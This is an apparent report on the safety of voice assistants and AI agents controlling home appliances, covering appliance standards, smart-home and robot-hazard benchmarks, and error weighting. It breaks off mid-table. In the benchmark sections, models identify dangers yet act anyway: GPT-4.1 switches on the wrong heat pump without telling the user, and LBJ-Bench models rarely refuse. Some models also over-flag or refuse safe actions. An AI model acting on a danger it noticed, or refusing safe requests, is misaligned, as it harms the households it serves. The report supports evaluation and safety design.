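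Under the old rule, opening the oven door cancelled remote mode, so the permission applied only to what was in the oven when remote mode was turned on. Under the new rule, a family could enable remote cooking in January, a child could hide a plastic toy in the oven in June, and the oven would still accept remote commands. A misheard request could then turn on the oven and melt the toy or set it on fire.

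The standard deals with this through a warning. *Important Safety Information*, from an oven manual, says the appliance is "configurable to allow remote operation at any time" and tells owners not to store anything flammable inside. This is a poor substitute for the door rule because the child hasn't read the manual. The looser rule does help people who cannot reach the oven, because they need someone else to press the button only once.

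UL 858 probably did not apply to the June, a countertop oven. UL's *Household Electric Cooking and Food Serving Appliances* describes a separate standard that covers toaster ovens, requires them to have protection against overheating and addresses remote control. Requiring owners to enable remote preheating by hand would have protected those who never used it from accidental remote starts, but those who did use it would have enabled it long before the night their oven came on.

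Many protective functions now depend on software, which an update could damage. According to Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2025), UL 858 will require makers from August 2028 to get the user's permission for remote updates to safety software, install them only while nothing is heating, and ensure that the protections still work afterwards. The permission is a weak safeguard because users can give it once, when they download the app. Testing the protections after an update is more useful.

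### Remote control of induction hobs

An induction hob heats the pan through a magnetic field. Since its 2017 revision, UL 858 has required induction hobs to work only with a suitable pan on them and to shut off if the pan is gone for more than 30 seconds. Someone then has to reset the hob by hand. A mistaken command therefore won't make an empty induction hob heat anything.

This makes remote control less dangerous, and a 2022 revision allows a limited form of it. It applies to hobs that measure the temperature while cooking and adjust the heat accordingly. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2023) lists the conditions:

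- Someone enables remote operation at the appliance.
- Someone turns on the burner by hand, in two steps.
- Remote commands do not work while the burner's own control is off.
- The temperature setting cannot exceed 600 degrees Fahrenheit (316 Celsius).
- The hob shows either the active setting or that someone is controlling it remotely.

An assistant can therefore change the heat under a pan that someone is already cooking with, but cannot start the burner in an empty kitchen. If it mishears a number, the food may boil over or burn. The temperature cap is below the point at which cooking oil usually ignites by itself. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2024) adds an oil ignition test that took effect in August 2026 and covers induction burners, including remotely controlled ones.

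The 2022 revision also permits turning the hob off remotely, as long as the hob confirms that it has received and carried out the command. Requiring the same confirmation from locks and heaters would prevent many false success reports. UL's *Standard for Household Electric Ranges* (2026) lists the changes in the July 2026 revision, none of which concern remote operation.

Outside the United States, many countries base their rules on standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2024) adds requirements for operating ovens and regulating induction hobs remotely. The committee recommends that countries adopt it between August 2025 and August 2027, one to three years after publication, so shops may sell ovens designed to the previous edition for some time.

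Some oven makers already require a physical step before a voice assistant can start the oven. Google Home can start an Electrolux oven only after someone has turned on remote control by tapping an icon on the oven's panel. Electrolux's *Google Assistant* attributes this requirement to safety and EU regulations. Once the oven is on, however, Google Home can always control it, so a misheard number could still raise the temperature.

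The IEC standard generally does not take into account children playing with the appliance, or people who cannot use it safely without supervision. Voice control makes this gap more important, because a child too small to reach the controls can still talk to the speaker. A button that someone must press before each use would keep some young children from starting the oven, while a setting that an adult enabled months ago would not.

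### How the second checks compare

A spoken PIN works well against accidents because overheard conversation rarely contains the right four digits in order. A stranger would also struggle to guess it, since three attempts at a random four-digit code give a chance of three in 10,000. But anyone in the room can hear the code, and an abusive partner may have chosen it.

PINs are hardest on people whose speech the assistant recognises badly. If it gets each digit right 95 per cent of the time, it gets a four-digit PIN right about 81 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent per digit, that falls to 24 per cent, and all three attempts fail about 44 per cent of the time if the attempts are independent. Under Amazon's rules, the person would then have to relink the account before unlocking the door by voice. Someone who relies on voice control because they cannot use a phone might need help relinking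 it.

A yes-or-no confirmation is easier to give and protects an empty home, since the heater stays off if nobody answers. It is less reliable when people are there. Suppose a family asks for the oven twice a week and the assistant misunderstands one request in 200. They would correctly answer "yes" to "Are you sure?" for nearly two years between errors, so they would probably say "yes" to the error too.

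A confirmation question that includes the details, like Google's example with the air conditioner, gives people a better chance of catching a mistake. Someone who wanted 18 degrees may notice the word "28", and someone who asked for the bedroom heater may notice "living room". But the question only helps if the person is listening and the assistant recognizes the answer correctly.

Recognising the speaker's voice helps stop the assistant from obeying the television and most visitors, but it doesn't help when the assistant misunderstands a family member, because that person's voice is authorised.

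None of these checks prevents a failure to act. Google requires a PIN to unlock a door, but if the assistant fails to act on a request to lock it, there is no action to check. Checks can also cause such failures. The 85-year-old man who needs his bedroom heater on a freezing night is worse off if he cannot get past the confirmation.

### Why an interlock works even when the model is wrong

A second check, such as a confirmation, makes a mistaken action less likely, while an interlock limits what the action can do. Suppose an assistant mistakenly starts heaters 1,000 times a year across many homes, and one in 100 of these starts would cause a fire without protection, or ten fires a year. A confirmation that catches nine in ten mistakes would reduce this to one fire a year. If an update then made the assistant misunderstand people ten times as often, there would be ten fires a year again, even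 with the confirmation.

Now suppose the heater has a cut-off that keeps it from getting hot enough to ignite anything nearby. If the cut-off always works, there are no fires, whether the assistant makes 1,000 mistakes or 10,000. If it fails one time in 1,000, there is one fire every 100 years at the lower mistake rate and one every ten years at the higher. In Christiano's terms, a working cut-off lowers ρ, the most damage that one decision can do.

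Engineers can also test an interlock more thoroughly than they can test a language model. People can phrase a request in countless ways, but a hob has only a small number of settings and states. A tester can send it every command with the control off and check that it stays cold. The result remains valid when the company replaces the assistant's model, as long as nobody changes the hob.

But an interlock covers only the dangers its designers anticipated and its sensors can detect. An induction hob can detect a missing pan, but an ordinary heater cannot detect wet towels on a rack in front of it. Its cut-off responds to overheating inside the heater, and may or may not trip before the towels get hot enough to burn. The heater might also warm a baby's room to a dangerous temperature without overheating itself.

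An interlock can also block something a person needs. An oven that requires a button press before every use is safer for a family with small children but useless to someone who cannot get to the kitchen. This is a reason to choose limits that fit the danger, such as a temperature cap or automatic shut-off, which protect both households without stopping either from using the oven.

### Heaters on smart plugs

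A smart plug sits between the wall socket and an ordinary appliance and turns the power on and off. If someone plugs in a heater and leaves its switch on, the assistant can start it at any time. The same goes for an iron, a slow cooker with a mechanical dial or an electric blanket.

Plugging an ordinary heater into a smart plug avoids the rules that make connected ovens safer. UL 858 requires someone to enable remote operation at the range because the range is built to accept remote commands. An ordinary heater isn't, so it has no remote mode to enable and can't distinguish a remote command from someone pressing the switch. The plug may meet every requirement for a plug without containing anything that detects heat. Each product can be safe when used as its maker intended, but together they create a remotely controlled heater that neither maker designed.

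The heater still has its own protections, such as a thermostat or a switch that cuts the power if it falls over, but these do not prevent it from starting in an empty room. The household may also have named the plug "bedroom plug", in which case the assistant may have no indication that it controls a heater. If the name is "bedroom heater", a language model could ask for confirmation, but this second check would again depend on the model.

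The plug could have its own interlock. Many smart plugs measure how much power they supply, so one could record that the last appliance drew 1,500 watts and stay off until someone pressed its button. A built-in timer could also turn the plug off after an hour, even if the internet connection failed. Neither limit would suit someone who needs the heater all night and cannot reach the plug. That person would be better off with a heater designed for remote control. Other households can avoid the problem by plugging the heater into an ordinary socket.

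## What current tests of home assistants measure

The more often an assistant makes dangerous mistakes, the more a household depends on confirmations and interlocks. Researchers have tested language models on thousands of household requests, but most of the scores do not separate dangerous mistakes from trivial ones.

### Four common measures

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
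| Word error rate | Transcription mistakes per word spoken | Which words were wrong |
| Correct interpretation | Requests for which the assistant picks the right action, device and setting | What it picked instead |
| False activations per hour | How often the device wakes by mistake | Whether it then carries out a command |
| Task success | Requests that leave the home in the state the person asked for | What the failures did to the home |

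Suppose someone says, "Turn the heater off when I leave." One system transcribes this as "turn my heater off when I leave" and another as "turn the heater on when I leave". Each gets one word in seven wrong, so both have a word error rate of 14 per cent, even though only the second error changes the command's meaning and starts a heater in an empty home.

Task success also doesn't measure how an assistant fails. Two assistants that each complete 95 of 100 requests get the same score, even if one apologises in the remaining five cases and the other operates the wrong device.

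### Simulated homes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to different models to compare their scores. Several recent ones cover home assistants. In *HomeBench*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) generated more than 170,000 written instructions for 100 virtual homes with at least 47 devices each. Some instructions are impossible, such as adjusting an air purifier in a storeroom that has none, and the model should then report an error.

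*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulates homes in which devices gradually change a room's temperature, humidity, light and air quality. Half of its 600 tasks are impossible, and many involve scheduling. *SMH-Bench* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, has 1,100 tasks in homes with up to 135 devices. *OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) uses spoken requests instead of written ones and adds a view of the room and the sounds in it.

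This table shows the model with the best overall results in each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Best model | Direct commands | A harder kind of request |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HomeBench* | o3-mini (January 2025) | 84 per cent | Several instructions at once, some of them impossible: 38 per cent |
| *SimuHome* | GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 86 per cent | Coordinating the timing of two or more devices: 56 per cent |
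| *SMH-Bench* | Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 94 per cent | Setting up automations: 64 per cent |
| *OmniSmartHome* | Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 81 per cent | Working out whose room "my room" is: 57 per cent |

The tasks differ too much to compare scores across rows, and newer models may score higher. But in all four benchmarks, models handled direct commands fairly well and did worse when a request needed more thought. Even a 94 per cent success rate would mean about one failure a day for a household that makes 20 requests daily.

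### Impossible and combined requests

In tests by Li and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly rejected 79 per cent of single impossible commands, but when an instruction consisted of several impossible commands, it never rejected them all. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised the success rate on these longer instructions from zero to 62 per cent, so the model was evidently capable of more than its score without examples suggested.

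Long instructions are also hard because every part has to be right. The mixed instructions contained about six operations on average, and o3-mini scored about 86 per cent on a measure of individual operations. If each of six operations independently had an 86 per cent chance of being right, all six would be right about 40 per cent of the time, close to the model's actual score of 38 per cent.

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, tested newer models on a sample of 250 of these mixed instructions. The best, a Grok 4 model from xAI, scored 89.9 per cent on individual operations, only slightly above o3-mini, though the set-ups differed. They also wrote tasks about recovering from failures, such as a power cut, a cloud outage or two sensors that disagree. None of the six models reached 50 per cent on the 25 tasks held back for testing. With so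 few tasks, the margins of error are mostly eight to ten percentage points, too wide to rank the models.

An impossible request can also lead to an action error. Seo and colleagues found that when someone asked for more heat in a kitchen without a heat pump, GPT-4.1 switched on the one in the living room. The model often identified such problems but acted anyway instead of telling the user.

### Scheduled actions and large homes

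Scheduling was the hardest part of the tests by Seo and colleagues, partly because the models got little feedback on scheduled commands. When a model sent an invalid direct command, the simulator returned an error message and the model could try again. In a closer analysis of four models, more than 40 per cent of the successful direct-control tasks involved such a recovery. For a scheduled command, the simulator confirmed only that it had registered the schedule, not that the command would work.

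Asking GPT-4.1 to review its own schedules hardly helped. It repaired at most 18.5 per cent of its failures when one action had to follow another device's cycle, and none when several devices had to be coordinated. When the researchers told it that the scheduled commands had failed, it repaired between 55 and 67 per cent. A home assistant could detect such failures by checking each device at the scheduled time. But if it then has to ask the user what to do, the person who wanted the heater off at midnight may already be asleep.

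GPT-5.1 was better at scheduling but took an average of 79 seconds to complete a direct command, compared with 23 seconds for GPT-4.1. Both were too slow to help a driver whose headlights have just gone out. The companies' products may use faster models for simple commands, and the times will have changed since 2025.

*SMH-Bench* confirms that automations are difficult. Gemini 3.1 Pro set up 64 per cent of them correctly when it had to look up the devices step by step, and 71 per cent when it received a summary of the whole home at the start. Looking things up worked better for vague requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 91 per cent of these correctly when it could inspect the home, and 61 per cent when it had only the summary. All the models compared by home size did worse in larger homes, which have more devices to confuse.

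### Pointing, sounds and "my room"

People often refer to a device without naming it. Jung and colleagues tested 16 models on such requests, including "turn that off" with a pointing gesture and a request to silence a humming noise. They scored separately whether the model found the right device and whether it achieved what the person wanted.

Gemini 3.1 Pro found the right device 86 per cent of the time and achieved the goal 73 per cent of the time. People who attempted the same tasks reached 95 and 82 per cent. The model nearly matched people on both measures when the request named the device, so most of the difference came from requests that relied on pictures and sounds.

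Four models' mistakes were analyzed more closely. When these models misread a gesture, they chose the device nearest the person's hand or body about half the time. When a person said "my room", the models often failed to look up who was speaking, and then mostly found no valid device or chose one in the room where the person was standing. If a father in the kitchen asks the assistant to turn off the heater in his room, the heater could therefore stay on.

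### Whether dangerous failures count for more

None of these four benchmarks penalizes a dangerous failure more than a trivial one. Li and colleagues warn that wrongly activating kitchen appliances or unlocking doors could be a serious safety risk, but they score all wrong operations alike. About a third of GPT-4o's errors were formatting mistakes, such as putting quotation marks around a setting, and these lower a model's score as much as unlocking the wrong door.

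The scores can also include failures that no resident would notice. GPT-4.1 sometimes made lights change brightness over two or three seconds. Seo and colleagues checked the result immediately, so they marked these tasks as failed. Waiting three seconds before checking raised the model's success rate on indirect requests from 44 to 62 per cent.

*SMH-Bench* is stricter about side effects. A model fails a task if it changes any device the request did not concern, even if it also does what the person asked. This rule would catch an assistant that switches off the reading lights and the headlights together. However, it counts changing an extra lamp and unlocking a door as the same failure.

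A company that uses such a score to improve its assistant would raise the score most by fixing the most common mistakes. These probably involve lamps and music, because people use those most. The score could rise considerably even if the assistant got no better at handling heaters.

### Recognising a hazard and acting on it

Other benchmarks focus on physical danger, but they test robots or programs that plan a robot's actions. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) modifies simulated kitchens so that a robot doing a chore encounters one of six kinds of hazard, such as a phone in the sink or an unattended stove. It tests eleven models separately on identifying the hazards in a scene and on choosing the robot's next action. The robot should remove the hazard before continuing the chore.

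*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models using written descriptions of homes instead of pictures. The models judged whether single actions were safe and then planned 243 longer tasks, such as boiling a potato or making breakfast. Each home contained about 12 potential hazards, including metal in the microwave and burners left on after cooking.

*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests the most recent models. The researchers took 57 candidate hazards from British housing guidance, an international guide to child safety and home-insurance surveys. They kept 17 that a simulated robot arm could cause, and built a benchmark, LBJ-Bench, of 91 dangerous scenes and 12 safe ones. In one dangerous scene, the robot is told to close a microwave while a cat is in the way of the door. None of the dangerous tasks can be completed safely, so the robot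 should refuse.

| Test | Model | When asked about the danger | When acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SafetyALFRED* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Identified 92.5 per cent of hazards | Corrected 60.1 per cent |
| *CAPSafe* | Gemini 3 Pro | Recognised 99.2 per cent of unsafe actions | Completed 78.2 per cent of tasks safely |
| LBJ-Bench | Claude Fable 5.2 | Called 93.4 per cent of dangerous instructions risky | Refused 72.2 per cent |
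| LBJ-Bench | GPT-6 Astra | Called 89.0 per cent risky | Refused 56.8 per cent |
| LBJ-Bench | GPT-6 Luna | Called 95.6 per cent risky | Refused 12.8 per cent |

The first row comes from only 100 examples, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro received a written description of the scene. With pictures alone, it identified 52.5 per cent of hazards and corrected 33.1 per cent. The result for Gemini 3 Pro is its best, achieved with safety guidelines, examples and a review of its own plan. Without them, it completed 35.8 per cent of the tasks safely.

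The LBJ-Bench figures come from reworded instructions, but the rewording made little difference overall. With the plain instructions, the twelve models that could refuse did so in 28.9 per cent of dangerous episodes and caused harm in 37.5 per cent. In the rest, they failed for other reasons, such as being unable to grasp an object.

### Why the two results differ

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers measured it. Models tend to answer "yes" when asked whether something is risky. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues found that nearly all the models they tested reported hazards in more than half of the scenes with no added hazards. Gemini 3 Pro wrongly rejected about 23 per cent of safe actions in the tests by Farag and colleagues. Chang and colleagues asked about risk only for the dangerous instructions, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100 per cent.

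A long task also gives a model more chances to fail than a single question does. If a model handled each of 12 hazards correctly 97 per cent of the time, independently, it would avoid all of them in only about 69 per cent of tasks. In the kitchen tests, choosing an action was harder than naming a hazard, because the model had to choose one particular correction and label it as removing the hazard.

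These differences do not explain everything. In about half the episodes where the robot arm caused harm, the model never mentioned the potential victim or never described the source of danger as a hazard. Reminding the models that the people and animals in the pictures were living beings reduced harm from 37.4 to 30.4 per cent. A reminder could hardly have helped models that lacked the knowledge, so some of them probably knew about the danger but did not consider it during the task.

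Torres-Fonseca and colleagues had a second copy of the model look for hazards and report them to the first. With Qwen 3 VL 32B, the share of hazards corrected rose from 19.7 to 32.5 per cent. The share rose from 0.7 to 71.1 per cent for misused appliances but fell from 71.2 to 43.7 per cent for fire hazards, so a separate safety check can make a model worse at something it already did fairly well.

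Noticing a danger is not always enough to prevent harm. In most episodes where Claude Fable 5.2 caused harm, it had noticed a danger and tried to work around it. For example, it placed medicine next to a baby while taking care not to touch the baby, guarding against a collision when the actual risk was poisoning.

Farag and colleagues also graded their hazards by severity. Two language models rated each hazard from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the average ratings into four levels. When three people at their organisation compared 30 pairs of hazards from different levels, the majority agreed with the ordering of 28 pairs. The tested models were generally good at spotting hazards at the highest level but worse at spotting those one level down, such as turning on a microwave with a sponge inside.

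The researchers used these grades to analyse the results but left them out of the main score, so a plan that uses a dirty plate counts as the same failure as one that starts a fire. Chang and colleagues likewise recorded only whether harm occurred, which gives damaged property and an injured child the same score.

### What carries over to a speaker

A robot needs to see objects, reach them and grip them. Some models in LBJ-Bench caused little harm only because they were bad at this. Qwen3-VL-235B caused harm in 3 per cent of dangerous episodes, but it failed in another 94 per cent. A smart speaker needs only to send a short message to turn on a heater, so a lack of these physical skills would not prevent harm in the home.

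Training can remove that accidental protection from robots too. After extra practice on harmless tasks, one robot-control model caused harm in 35 per cent of dangerous episodes, up from 19 per cent. It had learned to carry out more instructions, but its training contained no examples of refusing.

The finding about ordinary requests probably carries over best to voice assistants. In some LBJ-Bench scenes, the instruction was as harmless as "turn on the stove", and only the picture showed the danger. The models caused harm in about 50 per cent of these episodes, compared with 25 per cent when the original instruction stated the danger. Asking a smart speaker to turn on a heater with wet towels in front of it poses the same kind of problem, except that most speakers have no camera to show the towels.

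A speaker can still use information about the device and the household. If motion sensors indicate that nobody is home, it could ask before turning on the oven. The tests suggest that such a check should run separately for every risky action, since a model may miss the danger while handling a request. But if the check raised false alarms as often as the models in the kitchen tests did, it would suit only a few devices, as the defence against injected commands does.

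When Gemini 3 Pro's plans in *CAPSafe* were unsafe, the problem was usually how they left the kitchen, such as with the fridge open or a burner still on. A voice assistant can also make this kind of mistake, for example by starting a heater on request without arranging for it to stop.

### What these tests leave out

All of these benchmarks test language models with the researchers' own instructions and tools, not finished products such as Alexa+ or Gemini for Home. Amazon and Google build safeguards around the underlying models, so their products may fail more or less often than the models alone. Most of the smart-home tasks are also given as text. A model that scores 94 per cent on written commands will do worse if speech recognition changes "off" to "on" before the command reaches it.

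Some tests come closer to real use. Jung and colleagues recorded 272 requests acted out by five people in five indoor settings, although the devices were simulated. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez connected their agents to a working installation of Home Assistant, an open-source program for controlling homes. The installation included a real smart light and several dummy devices, but they left out critical devices to limit the risk. The earlier study of seven disabled people tested Alexa itself, and the researchers who injected commands into a Doubao phone also used a commercial product.

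*SMH-Bench* mentions two other smart-home benchmarks, SmartBench and SmartHome-Bench, that cover abnormal or safety-related situations. But none of the benchmarks described above follows ordinary households for weeks or months while guests visit, people rename devices and companies update the software. They also do not measure how often an overheard remark leads to an unwanted device action.

Long trials are necessary because the most serious mistakes may be rare. If an assistant makes a certain mistake once in 10,000 requests, a benchmark with 1,100 tasks has about a one in ten chance of catching it. A test would need about 30,000 requests for a 95 per cent chance. A hundred households that each make 20 requests a day would reach that number in about two weeks. If the mistake instead occurred once in 10,000 requests involving heaters and ovens, and these made up one request in 100, the same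 households would need about four years.

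## How to weigh errors by their consequences

When safety engineers count failures, they usually also consider what each one could lead to. They developed their methods for machines, cars and household appliances, but most also work for voice assistants with some changes.

### Harm and its probability

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. By this definition, a lamp that comes on in the wrong room usually does no harm.

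The probability of harm depends on how often people are exposed to a hazard, whether something sets it off, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. For example, laundry drying next to a space heater exposes people to a fire hazard. A mistaken command that turns the heater on sets off the hazard, but someone nearby may still be able to turn the heater off.

Under the guide, designers should consider everyone a product affects, not only its users, and expect predictable misuse by children, older people and people with disabilities. The guide treats some risk as unavoidable and defines a product as safe if the remaining risk is tolerable, which depends on "the current values of society".

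### The grades that carmakers use

ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electronics in road vehicles, turns these ideas into grades. Engineers combine a fault with a driving situation, such as sudden braking on a wet road, and grade the combination on three scales:

| Scale | What it measures | Range | A high grade in a home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly people could be hurt | S0 (no injuries) to S3 (possibly or certainly fatal) | A fire starts while the family is asleep |
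| Exposure | How often the dangerous situation occurs | E0 (practically never) to E4 (high probability) | Laundry dries in front of the heater every day |
| Controllability | Whether someone can avert the harm in time | C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control) | The heater starts in an empty house |

The three grades together determine how strictly engineers must guard against the fault, from level A to level D, the strictest. Combinations of low grades need only ordinary quality control. The highest grade on all three scales gives level D, and each step down on one scale generally lowers the level by one. In the Lynk & Co crash, losing the headlights at speed could have been fatal and was very hard to control. If driving on an unlit road counts as E3, the fault is level C.

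People are usually less able to control a fault in a home than in a vehicle. In a study of automated driving features for buses, the US Federal Transit Administration gave some faults a more favourable controllability grade because bus drivers are trained to handle them. People at home have no such training, and they may be asleep, out or too young to respond.

Exposure also varies more between homes than a single grade can show. The bus study used national averages but noted that a bus with a steep hill on its route climbs that hill on every trip. Similarly, a family that dries its laundry beside the heater every evening has far more exposure than the average household.

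Engineers can make any danger look rare by describing it in too much detail. It is fairly common for towels, blankets, curtains or toys to be too close to a heater, but a heater that starts on a December weekend while wet towels hang in front of it sounds like a freak event. The grade should cover every situation in which something is too close to the heater.

The severity scale covers only injuries to people, so a burglary in an empty house would be rated S0. ISO/IEC's definition of harm suits a home better because it also includes damage to property.

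The biggest mismatch is in what counts as a fault. ISO's *Road vehicles functional safety concept phase* excludes fire and heat unless malfunctioning electronics directly cause them. It also excludes how well a system performs when nothing is broken. Speech recognition that mishears one request in 200 may be working as designed, but the mistake can still turn on a heater. The car industry covers such dangers in a separate standard, ISO 21448, but an evaluation of a home assistant has to include them from the start.

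### A formula for expected harm

The three scales can become numbers. Car engineers do not include the frequency of the fault in their grades, because the grades determine how hard they must work to prevent it. To compare two assistants, however, one also needs to know how often each makes a given mistake:

expected harm = the sum, over all device actions, of *f* × *d* × *u* × *s*

- *f* is how often the assistant wrongly makes the action.
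- *d* is the chance that the circumstances are dangerous when it does (exposure).
- *u* is the chance that neither a person nor the device itself averts the harm (controllability).
- *s* is the severity of the harm.

The sum needs separate entries for missed actions, such as a heater that stays off on a freezing night. The timing rule for corrections helps estimate *u*.

The value of *u* should be estimated from the dangerous cases alone. Suppose a home is empty a quarter of the time, and people who are at home stop a wrongly started heater nine times in ten. Overall, nobody stops the heater in about a third of cases. But if the family puts laundry in front of it only when everyone is going out, nobody is home when the mistake is dangerous. The correct value of *u* is then 100 per cent, about three times the average.

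### Two assistants that are right 99 per cent of the time

Suppose two assistants each handle ten million requests, about as many as 1,400 homes would make in a year at 20 requests a day. Each makes 100,000 mistakes, so both are right 99 per cent of the time. All these numbers are assumptions.

The severity weights follow the EU's guidelines for consumer products. According to the *Risk Lexicon* from OPSS, the UK's product safety regulator, these guidelines sort injuries into four categories, from those that need only first aid to those that cause lasting harm or death. The example gives the categories weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. It gives a burglary the same weight as a fall that needs a doctor. It also treats every fire as life-threatening, which overstates the harm from small fires.

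| Wrong action | Dangerous if | *d* | *u* | *s* | Expected harm per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp goes off | Someone is on the stairs | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 10 | 0.00001 |
| Front door unlocks | A burglar tries the handle | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2 | 10 | 0.002 |
| Space heater starts | Something flammable is close | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 | 1,000 | 0.2 |
| Oven starts | Something flammable is inside | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 |

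The assistants differ only in which mistakes they make:

| Wrong action | Assistant A: mistakes | Assistant A: harm | Assistant B: mistakes | Assistant B: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp goes off | 99,900 | 1.0 | 97,000 | 1.0 |
| Front door unlocks | 60 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Space heater starts | 20 | 4 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Oven starts | 20 | 2 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Total | 100,000 | 7.1 | 100,000 | 303 |

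Assistants A and B are equally accurate, but B causes about 43 times as much expected harm. Mistakes involving locks, heaters and ovens make up only 3 per cent of B's errors but account for more than 99 per cent of its expected harm.

Relying on accuracy would also lead B's developers to make the wrong repairs. Halving its lamp mistakes would raise its accuracy to about 99.5 per cent but reduce the expected harm by less than 0.2 per cent. Halving its heater mistakes would reduce the expected harm by a third but raise its accuracy by only 0.005 percentage points.

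Multiplying such failure rates by the number of requests gives the expected number of failures in a whole country. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the two in the same way for chatbots. Ten million homes make about 73 billion requests a year. At the assumed rates, Assistant A would cause about 44 fires a year in those homes and Assistant B about 2,200.

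Investigators would probably notice 2,200 extra fires. The lack of reports of such an increase suggests that current assistants do better than B, or that few homes have connected heaters. But investigators could easily mistake 44 fires spread over ten million homes for ordinary heater fires.

Expected harm is an average, so it is the same whether the same number of fires are spread over a year or all happen on the night of a faulty update. Companies should also estimate the worst harm a single fault could do in one day.

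### What a clean test can prove

The formula requires the rate of each dangerous mistake, but the rarest ones may never occur in a test. If a mistake has a true rate of *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a higher rate would probably have produced at least one mistake. After *n* trials without the mistake, the true rate is therefore at most about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence, which is the rule applied earlier to Amazon's figures for Japan.

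In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the "rule of three" to surgeons who reported operations without complications. If no complications occur in n operations, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the complication rate is about 3/n. By the same rule, a benchmark with no dangerous mistakes is weak evidence that a model can safely control a heater. A model that made none in 1,100 tasks could still make one in every 370 requests.

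Showing that a mistake happens less than once in a million requests takes about three million trials without that mistake. At one trial every ten seconds, day and night, the test would take nearly a year. Google would update its home products about 25 times in that period, and strictly speaking, the results would apply only to the version tested.

The trials also have to be independent. Repeating "turn on the heater" three million times in one voice doesn't show how the assistant would handle "it's freezing in here". *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looked at AI developers' reports of zero or near-zero failures. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at a single task, and Anthropic's from tasks with 30 attempts each, so neither company's number of attempts can be treated as a number of independent trials. Unless a report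 gives the number of trials and its rounding rule, "0 per cent" might not mean that there were no failures.

Small tests are still useful for common mistakes. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how strongly 520 clean trials favour a safer model over one that fails twice as often:

| Failure rates compared | How much likelier a clean result is for the safer model |
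|---|---|
| 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 | About 14 times |
| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 | About 1.3 times |
| 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000 | About 1.003 times |

Kaur studied harmful answers from chatbots, but the same arithmetic applies to device actions. Testers can learn from a few hundred varied requests whether an assistant often confuses two lamps, but not whether it starts an oven by mistake once in 100,000 requests, however carefully they choose the test requests.

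### Making rare mistakes common

Testers can learn more from each trial by creating the conditions in which a bad assistant would fail. In Kaur's example, an unsafe model fails a test nine times in ten and a safe one fails it one time in ten. Passing that test once is as much evidence of safety as passing about 4,400 ordinary prompts where the failure rate is around one in 1,000. If both models fail a test equally often, the result provides no evidence of whether a model is safe, even if failures are common.

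*Fault injection* means deliberately causing a fault. To test a home assistant, engineers could jam a lock, cut the internet connection halfway through a command or give two heaters nearly identical names. They could also withhold information, as *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) does with 300 pairs of tasks for AI agents. It removes every combination of the critical evidence and records whether the agent then acts unsafely. For each agent, it separates the tasks that go wrong even with all the evidence from those that go wrong only when some is missing. In a home, a tester could switch off the motion sensor and see whether the assistant treats "no data" as "nobody is home".

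Testers can also alter the model itself so that it fails more often. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 runs of a model typically produced no failures. Its method alters the model's output probabilities until the failure is common enough to count, then estimates the original rate from those counts. The method was tested on flaws in computer code, so Amazon or Google would have to check that it works for device actions.

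The most useful way to test a heater may be to start it on purpose instead of waiting for the assistant to start it by mistake. Suppose 30,000 varied requests cause no unwanted start, and 3,000 deliberate starts with towels in front of the heater cause no fire. The upper limits are then one in 10,000 for an unwanted start and one in 1,000 for a fire after such a start. Multiplying them gives an upper limit of about one in ten million for the chance that a request leads to a fire. Showing this through requests alone would take 30 million of them. This method works only if the deliberate starts are at least as dangerous as the accidental ones would be.

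*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that multiplying upper limits exaggerates the risk. If both rates in the heater example were at their limits, both tests would come out clean only one time in 400, not one time in 20.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using the upper limit on a failure rate as a cautious estimate can lead to poor decisions. Judged by that limit, a heater with a reliable mechanical cut-off and only 100 clean tests would look much worse than one that caused two fires in 10,000 tests. Companies should therefore report their best estimate alongside the limit and consider what they know about the design.

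Some error rates are too low for any of these tests to measure. If an assistant receives 100 heater requests a year from each of ten million homes, a mistake that occurs once in a million requests happens 1,000 times a year. Showing that the mistake happens less than once a year across all those homes would take three billion trials without one. In that case, adding an interlock to the heater is a better use of effort than testing the assistant further.

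ISO/IEC give the same priority to physical protection. Designers should first remove the danger, for example by making a heater that cannot get hot enough to set cloth on fire. Where that is not reasonably possible, they should add guards such as a cut-off, and only then rely on instructions, which people may not follow.

### A test plan for a home assistant

A company can start by listing every device action and how it could go wrong. The bus study used seven standard phrases for this and identified 235 possible malfunctions in 55 functions. Applied to a heater, they give the following list:

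| Phrase | Example |
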